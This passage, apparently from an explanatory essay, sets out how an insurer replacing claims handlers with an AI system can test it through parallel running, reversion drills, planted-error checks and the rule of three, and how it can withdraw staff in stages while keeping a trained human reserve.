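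It may not keep all of them in practice. *The Institutional Window* uses a model by Singh and colleagues in which people learn only from cases that the AI gets wrong. To keep their skill steady, people must work on a share of cases equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, the share rises from 50% when the AI fails on one case in ten to 91% when it fails on one in a hundred, because people have fewer failures to learn from. The required share is lower if people also learn from checking correct answers.

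Parallel running goes further, because it covers every case. The insurer acts on the people's decisions and investigates every difference between those and the system's. It should end the comparison based on results, not on a fixed date, and should include a busy season, since a quiet spring provides little evidence of how the system handles hailstorm claims. This is the most expensive test, and it can miss errors that people and the system share, as when Michigan's fraud investigators followed the same rules as the software.

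### Switching the system off

All these tests can go well while people lose the ability to do the work without the system. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with a very good automatic checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. But it also stops keeping its people in practice, so when the checker first fails, the organisation detects 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the other. Letting skills fade minimises the organisation's expected costs, so this can happen without anyone being careless. These figures are calculated, but they show why a test with the system running can't measure how people would manage without it.

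In a reversion test, the insurer switches the system off and times the handlers doing the work themselves. The pass mark depends on how long customers can wait. Suppose the insurer can tolerate 6,000 waiting claims, which is five days' worth of new claims, and wants to be able to get through an outage of ten working days. Ten handlers fall behind by 900 claims a day and reach the limit on the seventh day. Twenty fall behind by 600 a day and reach it on the tenth. The insurer therefore needs twenty handlers, who must show in the drill that they can settle 600 claims a day with acceptable accuracy. Two days should be enough to expose expired passwords and missing instructions. The first drill is best limited to one team in a quiet week, with later drills held without notice.

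In another drill, the system stays on while testers feed wrong decisions on one type of claim into a copy of the queue and time how long the handlers take to notice. The contingency plan for the Phoenix pay system mostly covered what to do if the software stopped working, but the software kept running and paid people the wrong amounts.

Some industries already require regular practice. As Gan and Gan describe, American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months and pass an operating test every year. Those who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Counting practice is easier than measuring skill, but the annual test does both better than an untried contingency plan.

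### The rule of three

Some errors are so serious that even one in a thousand is too many, and showing that they are rarer than that takes a large test. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It follows from the chance of n trials in a row without a failure, which is (1 − p)^n when the true failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives approximately p = 3/n.

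| To show a failure rate below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through 3,000 cases without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

The rule rests on several assumptions, which real tests often break:

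- The trials are independent. Running 100 claims 30 times each does not count as 3,000 trials, because an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on the same task.
- The test cases resemble future ones. A random 3,000 claims will include only about 30 of a type that makes up 1% of the total, so for that type the upper limit is 10%.
- The system stays the same. A major update by the supplier restarts the count.
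- Checkers find every failure. If they find only a fifth, 3,000 apparently clean cases put the limit at 1 in 200.
- The tester fixes the number of cases in advance. Somebody who keeps starting again until a clean run appears will eventually get one.

If the system fails once in n cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the insurer could still support the same claim but would need roughly 4,750 cases. If the insurer extends the test only after seeing a failure, the chance that a system with a 1-in-1,000 failure rate passes rises from 5% to about 8%.

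### Withdrawing staff in stages

The insurer can combine these tests and let staff go only as the results come in. Suppose its forty handlers get 8% of claims wrong without the system, and the insurer counts an error as serious if it wrongly denies a customer a large payment. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a hospital would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Handlers | Result required to continue | Result that halts the withdrawal |
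|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running for three months | 40 | At most 65 wrong decisions in a blind sample of 1,000, and no serious errors in 3,000 cases (or one in 4,750) | More than 80 wrong decisions, or two serious errors |
| The system settles claims for three months | 30 | Handlers catch at least 85 of 100 planted errors in the claims they review | Fewer than 70 caught, or a queue that grows for four weeks running |
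| Six more months, including the storm season | 20 | A new blind sample meets the same standard, and handlers settle 1,200 claims in a two-day reversion test | More than 80 wrong decisions, or fewer than 1,000 claims settled |

If the system gets 65 out of 1,000 wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is just under 8%, which is the handlers' own error rate. A system only as good as the handlers would usually fail this test, but one with a true error rate of 5% would almost always pass. If the result falls between the two thresholds, the insurer fixes what it can and repeats the test once.

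Suppose that parallel running finds 58 wrong decisions and no serious errors. Ten handlers move to other work at the company, which keeps their old places open for six months. The remaining thirty then catch only 62 planted errors, so the company pauses the withdrawal. A manager discovers that they have been rushing to meet a daily target and drops the target. They catch 88 in a new test, and ten more handlers move. The next blind sample passes, but in the reversion test the remaining twenty settle only 1,130 claims, because some can no longer open the old forms. Once that is fixed, they settle 1,220, and the withdrawal ends with those twenty handlers still in place.

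The cuts would have to stop there even if the system were nearly perfect, because ten handlers could not cover a ten-day outage. In this example, the need for a fallback limits the cuts more than the system's accuracy does. Someone who isn't responsible for delivering the savings should decide whether to continue.

If the other work is worth the handlers' wages, the cautious approach saves the insurer 12.5 handler-years during the first year, whereas dismissing thirty people at once would have saved 30.

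### Who pays for people in reserve?

Keeping twenty handlers instead of ten costs the insurer a third of the wages it hoped to save, or about 3.3 million a year if dismissing thirty would save 10 million. If a long outage happens once in ten years, the reserve must prevent at least 33 million in losses each time to pay for itself, and for some insurers it won't. But between outages, the extra handlers can redo blind samples, work in the retained group and train newcomers. If the insurer would have paid for half of their time anyway, the break-even loss falls to about 17 million.

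A reserve of human skill becomes harder to justify as the system improves. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption. With weaker automatic checkers this costs nothing extra, since the organisation would keep that much skill anyway, but with the best checker it adds about 15% to costs. Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't replace the reserve, because skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If that takes four periods and a tenth of people's skill fades each period, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs.

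The organisation that keeps the savings should normally pay, because it chooses how many people to let go and would otherwise pass the risk to its customers. *The Institutional Window* considers legal liability as one way to give firms a reason to preserve fallback skill. But liability works poorly when customers don't know they have been wronged. A regulator could address this by requiring insurers to publish the results of their blind samples and reversion tests.

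A contract might require the supplier to pay for part of the transition by covering the extra handlers' wages until its system passes the agreed tests. A supplier that believes its own capability claim should expect to pay for only a few months, so the board could treat a refusal as some evidence that the supplier doubts the claim. However, small suppliers might refuse simply because they couldn't afford the risk.

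For essential services, letting each firm decide whether to keep a reserve of trained people may not work, because a firm that pays for one has higher costs than competitors that don't. A rule that applied to all of them would remove this disadvantage, and customers would pay slightly higher prices. Firms could also share a reserve, which would be cheaper but would protect them only against failures that happen at different times. If they all used the same AI supplier and it failed, they would all need the reserve at once.
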